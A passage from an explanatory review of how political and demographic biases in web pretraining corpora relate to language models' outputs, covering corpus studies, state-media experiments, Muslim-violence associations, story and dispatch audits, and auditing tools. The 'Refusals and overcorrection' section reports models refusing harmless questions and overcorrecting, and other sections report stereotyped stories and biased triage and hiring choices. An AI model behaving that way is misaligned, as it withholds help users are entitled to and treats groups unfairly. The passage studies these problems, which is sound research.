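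The studies also define "partisan" differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found nearly equal shares of left-leaning and right-leaning text in FineWeb, but they counted only text from hyperpartisan sites, which presumably excludes many moderately left-leaning newspapers. Ceron and colleagues had models classify individual documents, with instructions to consider both the issues a document covers and the positions it takes. A one-sided page about climate science could therefore count as left-leaning even if it never mentions a party or a policy.

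The instructions also listed "pro-choice" as a left-leaning term and "pro-life" as a right-leaning one. This is reasonable for finding partisan documents, but any differences in vocabulary between the left-leaning and right-leaning sets would then partly reflect the instructions.

### Support for particular policies

A left-leaning corpus doesn't lean equally far on every subject. Ceron and colleagues had language models decide whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. Their counts for RefinedWeb and The Pile give these levels of support among documents that took a side:

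| Policy | Usual supporters | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Left | 79% | 77% |
| Civil rights and minority protections | Left | 76% | 75% |
| A larger welfare state | Left | 68% | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 61% | 59% |
| Limits on immigration | Right | 46% | 46% |
| Law and order | Right | 43% | 42% |
| Spending restraint | Right | 29% | 27% |
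| Free-market economics | Right | 26% | 27% |

Immigration is the most evenly split topic. Only 514 documents in the RefinedWeb sample took a side on it, with 280 opposing tighter limits and 234 supporting them. These corpora do not strongly favour immigration, despite the overall ratio.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 politically sensitive topics in C4. The study had language models judge the text from several assigned political viewpoints, to avoid relying on one, and used equivalence tests to check whether the two sides were close enough to count as balanced. Text on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights leaned strongly progressive, while text on economic topics was fairly balanced.

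The two studies agree about social issues but not about economics, where Ceron and colleagues found some of the most lopsided results. C4 and RefinedWeb both come from Common Crawl, so a real difference that large between them would be surprising. More likely, the researchers chose different economic topics or their models classified documents differently.

C4 leans toward supporting LGBTQ rights, even though its blocklist deleted many pages that mention gay and lesbian people. The remaining text can be supportive on average and still contain too little writing by gay and lesbian people themselves.

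### What the correlations can show

Ceron and colleagues compared these document stances with the models' answers to the voting-advice statements, grouped into the same eight policies. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of a model and a dataset. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model with Dolma 3, and 0.88 for Falcon 2 with RefinedWeb. Five of the seven pairs involve Olmo 3 at different stages of training, so they are not independent tests.

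Pythia's correlation with The Pile was only 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's many unusable answers. Pythia was also the only model whose answers slightly favoured tighter limits on immigration, although The Pile's documents slightly opposed them.

A correlation near 0.9 is less impressive here than it sounds, because each one rests on just eight policies, which fall into two blocks. In RefinedWeb, all four left-leaning policies had majority support and none of the four right-leaning ones did. A model that gave every left-leaning policy full support and every right-leaning policy none would correlate at 0.91 with the levels of support in the table, slightly higher than Falcon 2's score. It would do so without having learned which policies within each block RefinedWeb's documents favour most.

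The correlation therefore shows little more than that the models and the corpora both lean left. There is slight evidence of a closer match on law and order, where most models had weak opinions and most datasets were fairly evenly divided. A better test would compare the models and corpora on narrower questions, such as the individual voting-advice statements, or within each block of four policies.

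The corpora are also too alike to tell apart. Across the eight policies, the four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and RefinedWeb and The Pile correlated at 0.997. Given two correlations among three things, the third must lie within this range:

r(model, B) = r(model, A) × r(A, B) ± √[ (1 − r(model, A)²)(1 − r(A, B)²) ]

With Falcon 2 as the model, RefinedWeb as A and The Pile as B, the result is between 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon 2 must therefore match The Pile about as well as it matches RefinedWeb, although its developers didn't train it on The Pile. The same high correlation makes it harder to explain Pythia's result by the corpus Pythia was trained on, since Falcon 2 learned from text with almost the same political profile.

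In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 32 points instead of eight. They asked eight models about US Supreme Court cases, including one on whether states could ban indoor religious gatherings during the pandemic. For each case, they searched five corpora for relevant documents and had Llama 3 70B rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a person's, so they were useful but far from exact.

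Two versions of OLMo correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on. Both were significantly closer to Dolma than to the surveyed opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. This is better evidence than eight data points can provide, but even a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation between cases.

The evidence for a link with one particular corpus is weaker. GPT-4o also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, although OpenAI hasn't published its training data. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, didn't correlate significantly with versions of the corpora it was trained on. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a corpus resembling its training data and at 0.48 with Democratic voters. Xu and colleagues compared these figures using the Williams test, which is for two correlations based on the same cases, and found that the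 difference could easily be due to chance. They warn against ranking possible influences on a model by correlation alone.

Some of their scores for Dolma are also hard to explain by a simple left lean. Documents about two rulings on access to Donald Trump's tax records averaged about 1.5, indicating strong opposition to the Court's decision, although roughly 85% of Democrats agreed with it. Many of these documents may have reported Trump's objections at length, or the wording of the question may have led the rating model to score them incorrectly.

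### A causal test with state media

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further by changing a model's training data. They studied Chinese state media rather than left- and right-leaning outlets, and looked for evidence at each step from the wording of articles to a model's answers.

Chinese newspapers publish many articles that follow government scripts. Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long stretches of wording that also appeared in 530,694 of these articles or in 198,872 articles from a state-approved news app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to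 24%, depending on the name.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a count based on outlets would have missed most of the state's wording. American columns also circulate on blogs and forums, so counting pages from Breitbart or HuffPost probably understates how far their phrases spread, though nobody has measured by how much.

The team continued pretraining three copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one on scripted news, one on unscripted state news about similar topics from the same years, and one on general Chinese web text. They then trained all three to follow instructions using the same English data. They asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

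After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. The scripted and unscripted news articles have similar topics and dates, so the difference between their effects is more likely to come from how they describe the government. The experiments with American partisan text lack such a control.

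The design still shares a weakness with those experiments because the added text came last in training. Llama 2's earlier training data also contained very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues say they can't tell how closely this setup resembles the training of commercial models.

They did find a consistent pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English versions of questions about China, without knowing which language had been used. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. The figure was close to half for questions on other subjects. Messing, a member of the team, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found that the differences remained. But ordinary Chinese writing may also be more favourable to China than English writing is, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of state media.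 *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries (2026)* has since identified state media from many other countries in pretraining corpora.

The effect of American partisan outlets is probably smaller. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. Partisan outlets repeat phrases such as "illegal immigrants", but they publish in English, the most common language in training data, and their opponents write about the same subjects.

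You et al. also trained models further to test whether they could pick up C4's political leanings, and concluded that political bias in web corpora can carry over into a model's output. Their test has the same limitation as the other experiments with added text.

### From policy support to words about groups

Even a perfect measure of a corpus's policy stance wouldn't show how its documents describe a group. Suppose that 1,000 sentences in a corpus mention transgender people, 750 of them in documents that support their legal rights and 250 in documents that oppose them. If "threat" appears in 2% of the first set and 20% of the second, it appears in 65 of the 1,000 sentences. If it appears in 0.5% of all sentences in the corpus, we would expect five by chance. "Threat" would then be 13 times as common near the group's name as expected, a PMI of 3.7, even though three-quarters of the sentences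 that mention the group come from supportive documents.

A model trained on this corpus might give answers that support transgender rights when asked about policy and still associate transgender people with danger. If it detected the style of the opposing documents in a prompt, the probability it assigns to "threat" could rise towards 20%.

Documents that support a group can also contain negative words near its name, as articles about sexism do. Ceron and colleagues found that gender equality and the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities were distinctive topics of left-leaning documents. The typical words for one of these topics included "women" and "stereotypes", and those for another included "women", "racism" and "police".

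The documents that researchers collect for a policy question may also differ from a corpus's other text about the same group. In Xu and colleagues' data, Dolma's documents on whether employers can fire transgender workers averaged 4.87 out of 5 in support of the ruling that protects those workers, the highest score of the 32 cases. The search used terms about firing and the federal employment commission, so it probably favoured legal news and advice for employers. A hostile article about school restrooms would be unlikely to match those terms, but could still affect what a model predicts after "transgender".

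These comparisons leave out most of the text. About 95% of the pretraining documents that Ceron and colleagues classified were neutral, and the largest groups of these included casual conversation, fiction and cancer research. Words such as "women" appear in all three. Romance novels may influence what a model associates with women more than editorials do, even if they don't affect the corpus's political ratio.

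The studies of whole corpora are therefore indirect evidence about demographic associations. A direct test would count the words near each group's name in several corpora, then check whether the models trained on them show the same differences. *Cross-Care* attempted part of this test with diseases in The Pile, and found that the models' rankings of demographic groups poorly matched those in the corpus.

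## What later training changes and what remains

Most people use chatbots rather than base models. Chatbots have been through post-training, which can weaken an association from the training corpus, hide it, or push the model in the opposite direction. Researchers have tracked these effects longest for the association between Muslims and violence.

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the text "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. Sixty-six of the continuations contained violent words, compared with about 15% when the sentence was about Christians. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 wasn't repeating a few memorised headlines. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, had already reported that "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" were among the 40 words most strongly associated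 with Islam in GPT-3's output.

The count of 66 is rough because the program searched for strings such as "shot" and "ax", even inside longer words. A story about taxes would have counted as violent, and so would one of the paper's own examples, in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka". But Abid and colleagues used the same word list for every religion, so these errors can't easily explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

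Putting a compliment first, as in "Muslims are hard-working," reduced the share of violent continuations to 46% across 50 positive adjectives and to 20% with the six best. "Calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" worked well, apparently because the stories turned to expensive meals. The compliments seem to have changed the topic of the stories more than they weakened the association between Muslims and violence.

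### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make it less toxic, and called the result InstructGPT. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the test on this model. They used the names of three religious groups, then made-up names typical of each religion, then the names of celebrities. They read the violent continuations and counted only those in which the character from the prompt committed a crime.

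| Prompt | Muslim | Christian | Hindu | Prompts per religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious label | 5 | 0 | 0 | about 200 |
| Common names | 18 | 8 | 4 | about 160 |
| Celebrity names | 9 | 1 | 4 | about 160 |

With the label "Muslim", only 2.5% of the continuations were violent. The stricter definition explains part of the drop from 66%, but not most of it. In 27% of the violent texts that Hemmatian and Varshney found, someone else was the perpetrator, and in 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. If the same proportions held in GPT-3's output, the stricter definition would have lowered its figure to between 38% and 48%.

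Muslim names brought the rate back up to about 11%. Hemmatian and Varshney suggest that the training had mostly corrected the link between the group's label and violence, so names could still prompt violent completions. Part of the increase may simply come from the prompt's wording, since a full name followed by "walked into a" reads like the start of a crime report, and violence rose for Christian and Hindu names too. But the wording can't explain why the rate stayed highest for Muslim names, or why bombs and terrorism appeared only in the Muslim stories, while armed robbery was about equally common for all three religions.

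ChatGPT, a later model from the same company, lost some of the earlier improvement. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney ran the test on it in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023). Muslim names led to violent completions about as often as they had in InstructGPT, but the plain label "Muslim" did so much more often than in InstructGPT, though still less often than in GPT-3.

No one seems to have repeated the joke test exactly on the leading models of 2026. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found models still linked Islam with violence and terrorism. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) notes that few papers examine in any depth how models treat religion.

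### What raters can see in one answer

Post-training can remove a link from answers to direct questions and leave it in stories because of what the training rewards. Preference training usually tries to raise the ratings of a model's answers without moving the model too far from where it started. Under ideal conditions, the result is:

q_new(y | x) ∝ q_old(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here x is the prompt, y is a whole answer, r is its rating, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. For any two answers to the same prompt, it follows that:

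new odds = old odds × exp( (r₁ − r₂) / β )

At a rate of 66%, the odds of a violent continuation are about 1.9 to 1. Lowering the rate to 2.5% means dividing those odds by 76, so raters must score violent continuations far below the others, which is easy when the violence is explicit in the text.

Now suppose a user asks for a story about a Muslim shopkeeper, and the base model makes him an immigrant in 80% of its stories. Nothing is wrong with any single one of these stories, so raters will score it the same as a story about a locally born shopkeeper. That makes r₁ − r₂ zero, and the odds stay at four to one. Someone would have to count hundreds of stories to see the pattern, and raters don't see it because they compare only two answers at a time.

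Real training falls short of this ideal, and the program that stands in for human raters may have biases of its own. Instruction training also changes how the model interprets a prompt. A base model continues "Two Muslims walked into a" as it would any scraped text, but a chatbot may treat it as a request for a joke and decline, because it was trained on example answers that included refusals.

### Sorting words

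Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, showed how far direct and indirect tests can differ. On BBQ, a test made of questions such as which of two people committed a crime, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information 98% of the time. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a list of words and told them to write one of two group names after each. The score runs from −1 to 1:

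bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the bias score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When it sorted 16 pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it assigned every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant one to "black", for a score of 1. Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared. Bias was strongest for race and weakest for religion, and larger models tended to score higher.

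A score of 1 may not indicate a strong preference, because the instructions force a choice and even a slight preference can lead the model to choose the same way every time. The model may also treat the exercise as a puzzle about which words people associate with which group.

Some associations in these tests reflect factual knowledge. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test on Dutch street slang, which draws on languages such as Sranan and Moroccan heritage languages. Models linked the slang with people from a migration background, as did the Dutch speakers in the study, and the link was stronger in larger and newer models. The slang did develop among migrants and their children, so a model with more information about it should make the link more readily. Oldenhof and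 colleagues warn against reading human psychology into the word "implicit", which for a model describes only the test method.

### Stories from 23 recent models

*StereoTales* (2026), the broadest current measurement, uses short stories instead of forced choices. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for about 650,000 stories in 10 languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and one situation, such as a job interview. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's other traits.

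The researchers measured each link by its lift, the ratio whose logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). A lift of 2 means that a trait appeared twice as often with a given group as it did overall. They kept statistically significant links with a lift of at least 2, and 247 people in the United Kingdom judged which of these links reinforced harmful stereotypes.

Every model produced harmful demographic links in its stories, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones. More capable models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful links despite scoring 99.7% on BBQ, so we can't infer much about the stories a model writes from a nearly perfect score on questions about stereotypes.

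The researchers' website lists the links behind these totals. This selection covers the four groups, with two others for comparison:

| Prompt gives | Character is more often | Models, of 23 | Languages, of 10 | Lift by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office support job | a woman | 6 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Low income | a woman | 0 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Low income | an immigrant | 6 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Healthcare job | an immigrant | 0 | 10 | 1.8 |
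| Muslim | an immigrant | 0 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Low income | Muslim | 1 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Transgender | single | 6 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Transgender | an immigrant | 0 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Christian | poorly educated | 12 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Basic education | conservative | 7 | 10 | 3.7 |

The third column gives the number of models in which the link passed the cut-off when Le Jeune and colleagues pooled all the languages. The lifts come from a separate analysis by language. Several lifts are below 2, presumably because they are averages over models that show the link strongly and models that barely show it.

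In the pooled results, no harmful link to Muslims appeared in more than one model. Twelve models made Christian characters poorly educated, and 18 made them disproportionately African. The researchers suspect that models associate the label "Christian" with particular groups, such as working-class Latin American immigrants in English stories. If so, a stereotype about immigrants can show up in the scores for Christians.

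This test can't show whether models still associate Muslims with violence, because its 79 traits cover matters such as income, job, health and marital status, but not crime or character. If a model made every Muslim character a bomber but gave them ordinary jobs and other measured traits, the test would not detect the bias.

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that many models share the same links because they share pretraining data and post-training methods. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the stories with a corpus. Something else must also explain some of the differences between models. GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its characters women, while GPT-5 Mini, from the same company, made about 60% of them men.

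### Muslims in emergency calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested decisions instead of words. They had 11 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read transcripts of emergency calls and choose one of five levels of urgency. Each call came in two versions, one of which gave a suspect or bystander a Muslim name or an item of dress such as a hijab or turban. (Many men who wear turbans are Sikhs, so that cue is a loose one.)

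The cue affected how urgent the models considered a call when the facts were ambiguous, but made no difference to any model when the caller described an attack in progress. For a man who left a bag in a subway station, the cue raised the urgency by an average of 0.39 levels in English, with increases in nine of the 11 models. For a man standing near a monument with a backpack, it lowered the urgency by an average of 0.23 levels, largely because of a 1.67-level drop in Claude's rating.

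The average effects are less certain than their small p-values suggest. The models ran at temperature zero, and each transcript came with only 10 opening and closing phrases, so the 30 repetitions were mostly the same 10 texts run three times.

In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) took 12,000 Reddit posts in four languages, had models choose between two versions of each (one naming Christians and the other Muslims, for instance) and repeated every question 10 times. Religion got the highest score for every model in every language. The score measures only how lopsided the 10 choices were, so a model that chose the stereotype every time and a model that rejected it every time would both get 1. The study also doesn't provide a second current result on religion, because its six models, which include GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, date from 2023 and 2024.

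Low scores are just as ambiguous. Ten coin flips would score 0.246 on average, and the commercial models mostly scored below that, so their answers were more evenly split than chance would predict. One possible cause is that the models tend to pick whichever answer comes first. With the order evenly balanced, a model that always did this would choose each kind of answer five times and score zero, whatever it associated with Muslims.

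### Transgender people in word tests and queues

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. When asked directly, every model said it is wrong to attribute negative traits to transgender people. But when the models had to sort words between "transgender" and "cisgender", most results showed bias against transgender people in both English and Spanish. The bias was most consistent for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

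The risk words are hard to interpret because they include "assault", "harassment" and "suicide", which often appear near "transgender" in articles about what transgender people suffer. The same problem arises with "killing" near "refugees". This explanation fits truthfulness words such as "fake" and "deceptive" less well, since they echo the accusation that transgender people are pretending.

The researchers then had the models manage queues at medical clinics by choosing which of two invented patients, one transgender and one not, would go first. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured the transgender patient for mental health care and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models favoured the other patient for gynaecology and breast care.

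GPT-4o explained one gynaecology decision by writing that a woman who is not transgender is the clinic's typical patient. This is bad reasoning, because both patients were already in the queue, and how rarely transgender men visit such clinics has no bearing on how urgently one of them needs an appointment. Giving the patients equally urgent symptoms reduced the differences but didn't remove them. Asking the models for an explanation helped in gynaecology, but in mental health it strengthened the preference for transgender patients.

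### Women and immigrants

Newer results for women are mixed. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) summarises earlier research in which generated stories tied female characters to family and appearance and gave them less power than men. *StereoTales* found a link between women and office support work in only six of 23 models. In Gadhia's results for Olmo 3, each stage of post-training added more women to the stories, which also suggests that later training changes how often women appear. In the emergency calls, models rated a woman being followed home as more urgent than a man in the same situation, by 0.27 levels in English and 0.37 in Chinese, and no model did the reverse. It is debatable whether this is a bias or a sensible view of the danger.

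The evidence about immigrants is more limited. Besides the story results, there is *SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Spanish-language test built from Latin American sayings, with migrants as one of its four subjects. The paper points out that American stereotypes of migrants concern illegality and poor English, while Venezuelans in Colombia are accused of stealing jobs. Methods that reduced bias in English did not carry over well to Spanish. A model could therefore learn to avoid "illegal immigrants" in English and still repeat a stereotype unfamiliar to its English-speaking raters.

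Researchers rarely repeat the same test over several years, so it is hard to say which groups have gained most. Muslims are the exception. The association between the word "Muslim" and violence fell steeply after GPT-3, then partly returned. Models have clearly improved at recognising stereotypes about women, but their decisions and stories show a mixture of old and new patterns. For immigrants and transgender people, there is no comparable earlier figure to measure change against.

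### Whether a stereotype survives training for a task

The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes from pretraining carry over into a model's behaviour on a task after developers have trained it for that task. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reports little support for it. Changing the amount of bias in a model before training it on two classification tasks had little effect on how unfair the finished classifiers were. Bias in the task's training examples better explained the differences in unfairness. Pretraining still mattered to some extent, because simple changes to word counts in those examples did little to correct a pretrained model.

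In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues reported a case where bias from pre-training carried over to models that summarise articles. A model could assign a person the nationality their name suggested, even when the article didn't support it. This happened more with models that reworded the article than with models that stuck closely to its wording. Training on different summaries reduced the number of invented facts but didn't change the kind of stereotype behind them.

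The two results are fairly consistent. A classifier chooses from a few labels and learns from thousands of labeled examples, so pretraining has little effect on its choices. A model that writes freely has to fill in details, which it draws from what it learned in pretraining. Chatbots are much closer to the second case. The partisan RoBERTa copies are somewhere in between, since their overall scores on hate speech were almost equal but differences between target groups remained.

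Bai and colleagues offer more direct support for transfer. Their word-sorting scores predicted the models' decisions better than an older embedding-based measure did. However, they wrote the decisions to match the word tests. In one, the model chose which of two children, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". This nearly repeats the word test, so some of the agreement comes from the study's design. The hiring questions are better evidence. In those, GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job and the Black candidate for the secretarial one.

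### Refusals and overcorrection

Refusals can protect a group from insults, but they can also make a model look fairer than it is. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 48 of the other 80, it is biased in 60% of its answers but in only 48% of all the questions, and a report could honestly give either number. The models Bai and colleagues tested declined about 20% of the decision questions, while fewer than 1% of the replies in Guey and colleagues' emergency-call test were refusals or unclear.

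Refusing too much also harms users. A Muslim user who asks about a verse on warfare, or a transgender user who asks about surgical risks, needs an answer rather than a lecture. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) studies a similar mistake, in which moderation systems flag harmless comments. Few figures are available on how often the latest models refuse harmless questions about each of the four groups, so it is unclear who is most affected.

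Overcorrection means treating a group more favourably than the facts of a case justify, in order to avoid treating it worse. The monument call may be an example, as may another emergency call in which someone reports that a man is following them at night. When the caller described the man as Black, the models rated the call 0.22 levels less urgent in English. If post-training taught the models that suspicion of Black or Muslim men is often prejudice, they may have applied that to a caller who was in danger.

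But a model can also infer something about the caller from the cue. A person who reports a man in a turban for standing near a monument may be calling because of the turban, and a careful human dispatcher might discount that call too. An abandoned bag is suspicious whoever left it, which would explain why the cue didn't lower the urgency there. Guey and colleagues didn't include a version in which the caller mentioned a neutral detail, such as a baseball cap, so they can't separate these explanations.

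Instructions to be fair don't reliably help. When Le Jeune and colleagues told models to create diverse and inclusive characters, the stories had about as many harmful associations as before, but telling the models not to use stereotypes worked better.

### The case that finished models favour progressive wording

Some researchers argue that the main bias in finished models now favours the political left. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compared chatbots' writing on policy with the vocabulary of members of Congress, and found that the chatbots' language was closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu's *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (2026) used 1.9 billion data points to test how models treat named politicians, countries and companies. The models favoured left-wing politicians and penalised right-wing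 ones.

This side of the debate could fairly cite *StereoTales*. All 23 models in the study made conservative characters retired more often than other characters, and 22 made them old more often. Eighteen models also made progressive characters disproportionately single. But the link between a basic education and conservative views was among the strongest in the study, and it is hard to imagine developers overlooking a similar result about Muslims.

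The models' own judgements of harm are uneven too. Compared with the British panel, they rated stereotypes about gender and transgender identity as more harmful and stereotypes about political views as less harmful. They also rated stereotypes about immigrants and religious groups as less harmful than the panel did, which is evidence against a simple progressive bias. The gaps were small, at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and nearly 90% of the panel was white.

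The origin of such preferences is less clear. Post-training is often blamed, and it can shift a model's political stance. But Elbouanani and colleagues found that instruction training reduced bias overall, while larger models showed more of it. Their overall measure also covers countries and companies, so it doesn't show whether the preference for left-wing politicians shrank. If that preference did shrink, it probably began in pretraining, on corpora that contain more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

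Wording about groups can also come from sources that neither developers nor raters control. In 2013 the Associated Press told its writers to stop calling people "illegal immigrants", and hundreds of newspapers print its stories. A model that avoids the phrase may have learned this from wire reports, from raters who disliked it, or from a developer's written policy, and the text looks the same in each case. A conservative reader may reasonably object to the result whatever its origin. To find the origin, someone would have to compare how often a base model and its finished version choose "illegal" or "undocumented" after the same prompts.

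## Why these associations are hard to audit

To find out whether a model learned to link "immigrants" with "illegal" from right-leaning pages, an auditor would have to search its training corpus, sort the relevant pages by source, and show that those pages changed the model. Outsiders can't search the corpora of the most popular chatbots because the companies keep them private. A few open models allow such a search, but the auditor still has to deal with rare words, pages that mix several people's writing, and unreliable tests of the finished model.

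### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, on whether they publish 100 kinds of information about their main model. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall probably reflects a harder test, since 55 of the 100 items were new and the team made several others stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

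Five of the items cover the training data's size, its languages, the kinds of material in it, whether any third party has direct access, and whether someone could rebuild it from the description. The 13 companies earned 15% of these points on average, and eight earned none. IBM earned all five, and without IBM the average would be about 8%. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for stating how much data they used.

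Another 12 items cover how a company obtained its data. The developer AI21 Labs earned 11 of these points but none of the five points for data content, so a company can be open about where it gets text and still reveal little about what the text contains.

Even a perfect score on the index would not provide enough information for an audit of word associations. Its criteria include the five largest public datasets a company used and the name of its web crawler. A company could meet the first criterion by naming Common Crawl, without disclosing whether it kept any pages from Breitbart or the *Guardian*.

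Lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing more about their training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a detailed list of sources could help future plaintiffs. But Wan and colleagues point out that IBM is subject to the same laws and still earned every point for data transparency, so they attribute much of the secrecy to choice.

A developer can release a model for download without releasing its corpus. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model, data and code. Such releases come mostly from nonprofits, universities and public bodies, which the transparency index doesn't score.

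### Clues about closed corpora

Outsiders can learn a little about a private corpus from robots.txt files, which show which outlets a company's crawler may visit, and sometimes from lawsuits. Baack notes that the *New York Times*, in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft, pointed out that Common Crawl held a substantial amount of the newspaper's content when ChatGPT was launched. This shows that the text was available, but not how much of it OpenAI kept or how often training repeated it. Companies also run their own crawlers, and Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that nobody outside the companies knows how these crawlers find and prioritize pages.

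Another approach is to test the model itself for signs that it was trained on a passage. A membership inference test checks whether a passage is more predictable to the model than similar text it has not seen. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several such tests on the Pythia models, whose training corpus is public, and found that most did hardly better than guessing. Models are trained on most pages only once or a few times, so a single page has little detectable effect. Such a test could detect a speech that appears on a thousand sites, but probably not a single column about immigrants.

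Researchers can also use a public corpus as a stand-in for a company's private training data. This is reasonable for ordinary web text, because the public corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared had similar political profiles. But it can't show the effect of a private licensing deal with a newspaper, or of the company's own filters and sampling weights.

### Too few documents in a random sample

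Even a published corpus is too large to read, so researchers often study random samples. Suppose "transgender" appears in 1 of every 2,000 documents. A random sample of 200,000 would contain about 100 documents with the word. If 5% of those come from right-leaning outlets, the sample has only five such documents, and another sample might easily have two or nine. If "children" appeared in two of the five, the true share of right-leaning documents containing "transgender" that also contain "children" could be anything from about 5% to 85%.

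The table gives the number of right-leaning documents needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in how often a word appears, assuming at least as many left-leaning ones. The last column uses the speed of Ceron and colleagues' classifier, about 100,000 documents a day.

| Share of left-leaning documents with the word | Share of right-leaning documents with the word | Right-leaning documents needed | Random sample needed | Days to classify |
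|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 3.3 million | 33 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 | 8.0 million | 80 |
| 2% | 6% | 376 | 15 million | 150 |

The last row is the most relevant to hostile vocabulary, because words such as "threat" or "deceptive" will appear in only a small share of documents, even in the group that uses them more. These figures are optimistic because they ignore reprinted stories.

The full C4 corpus has 365 million documents, so at these rates about 182,500 would contain "transgender", and about 9,100 of those would come from right-leaning outlets. It therefore makes sense to search for the word first and classify only the documents that contain it, which would take the classifier less than two days for "transgender" in C4.

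### Searching a whole corpus

Two tools make such searches practical. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built WIMBD, short for *What's In My Big Data?*, and used it to compare ten corpora, including C4 and The Pile. Its search function works like a book's index, listing the documents that contain each word. A researcher can retrieve every document that contains "transgender" and then read or classify them.

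Infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) is better suited to counting phrases. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All the positions where "illegal immigrants" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. To find the first one, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Even with five trillion tokens, it needs only about 42 steps to find the first and as many to find the last. Counting the positions from first to last gives the number of times the phrase occurs.

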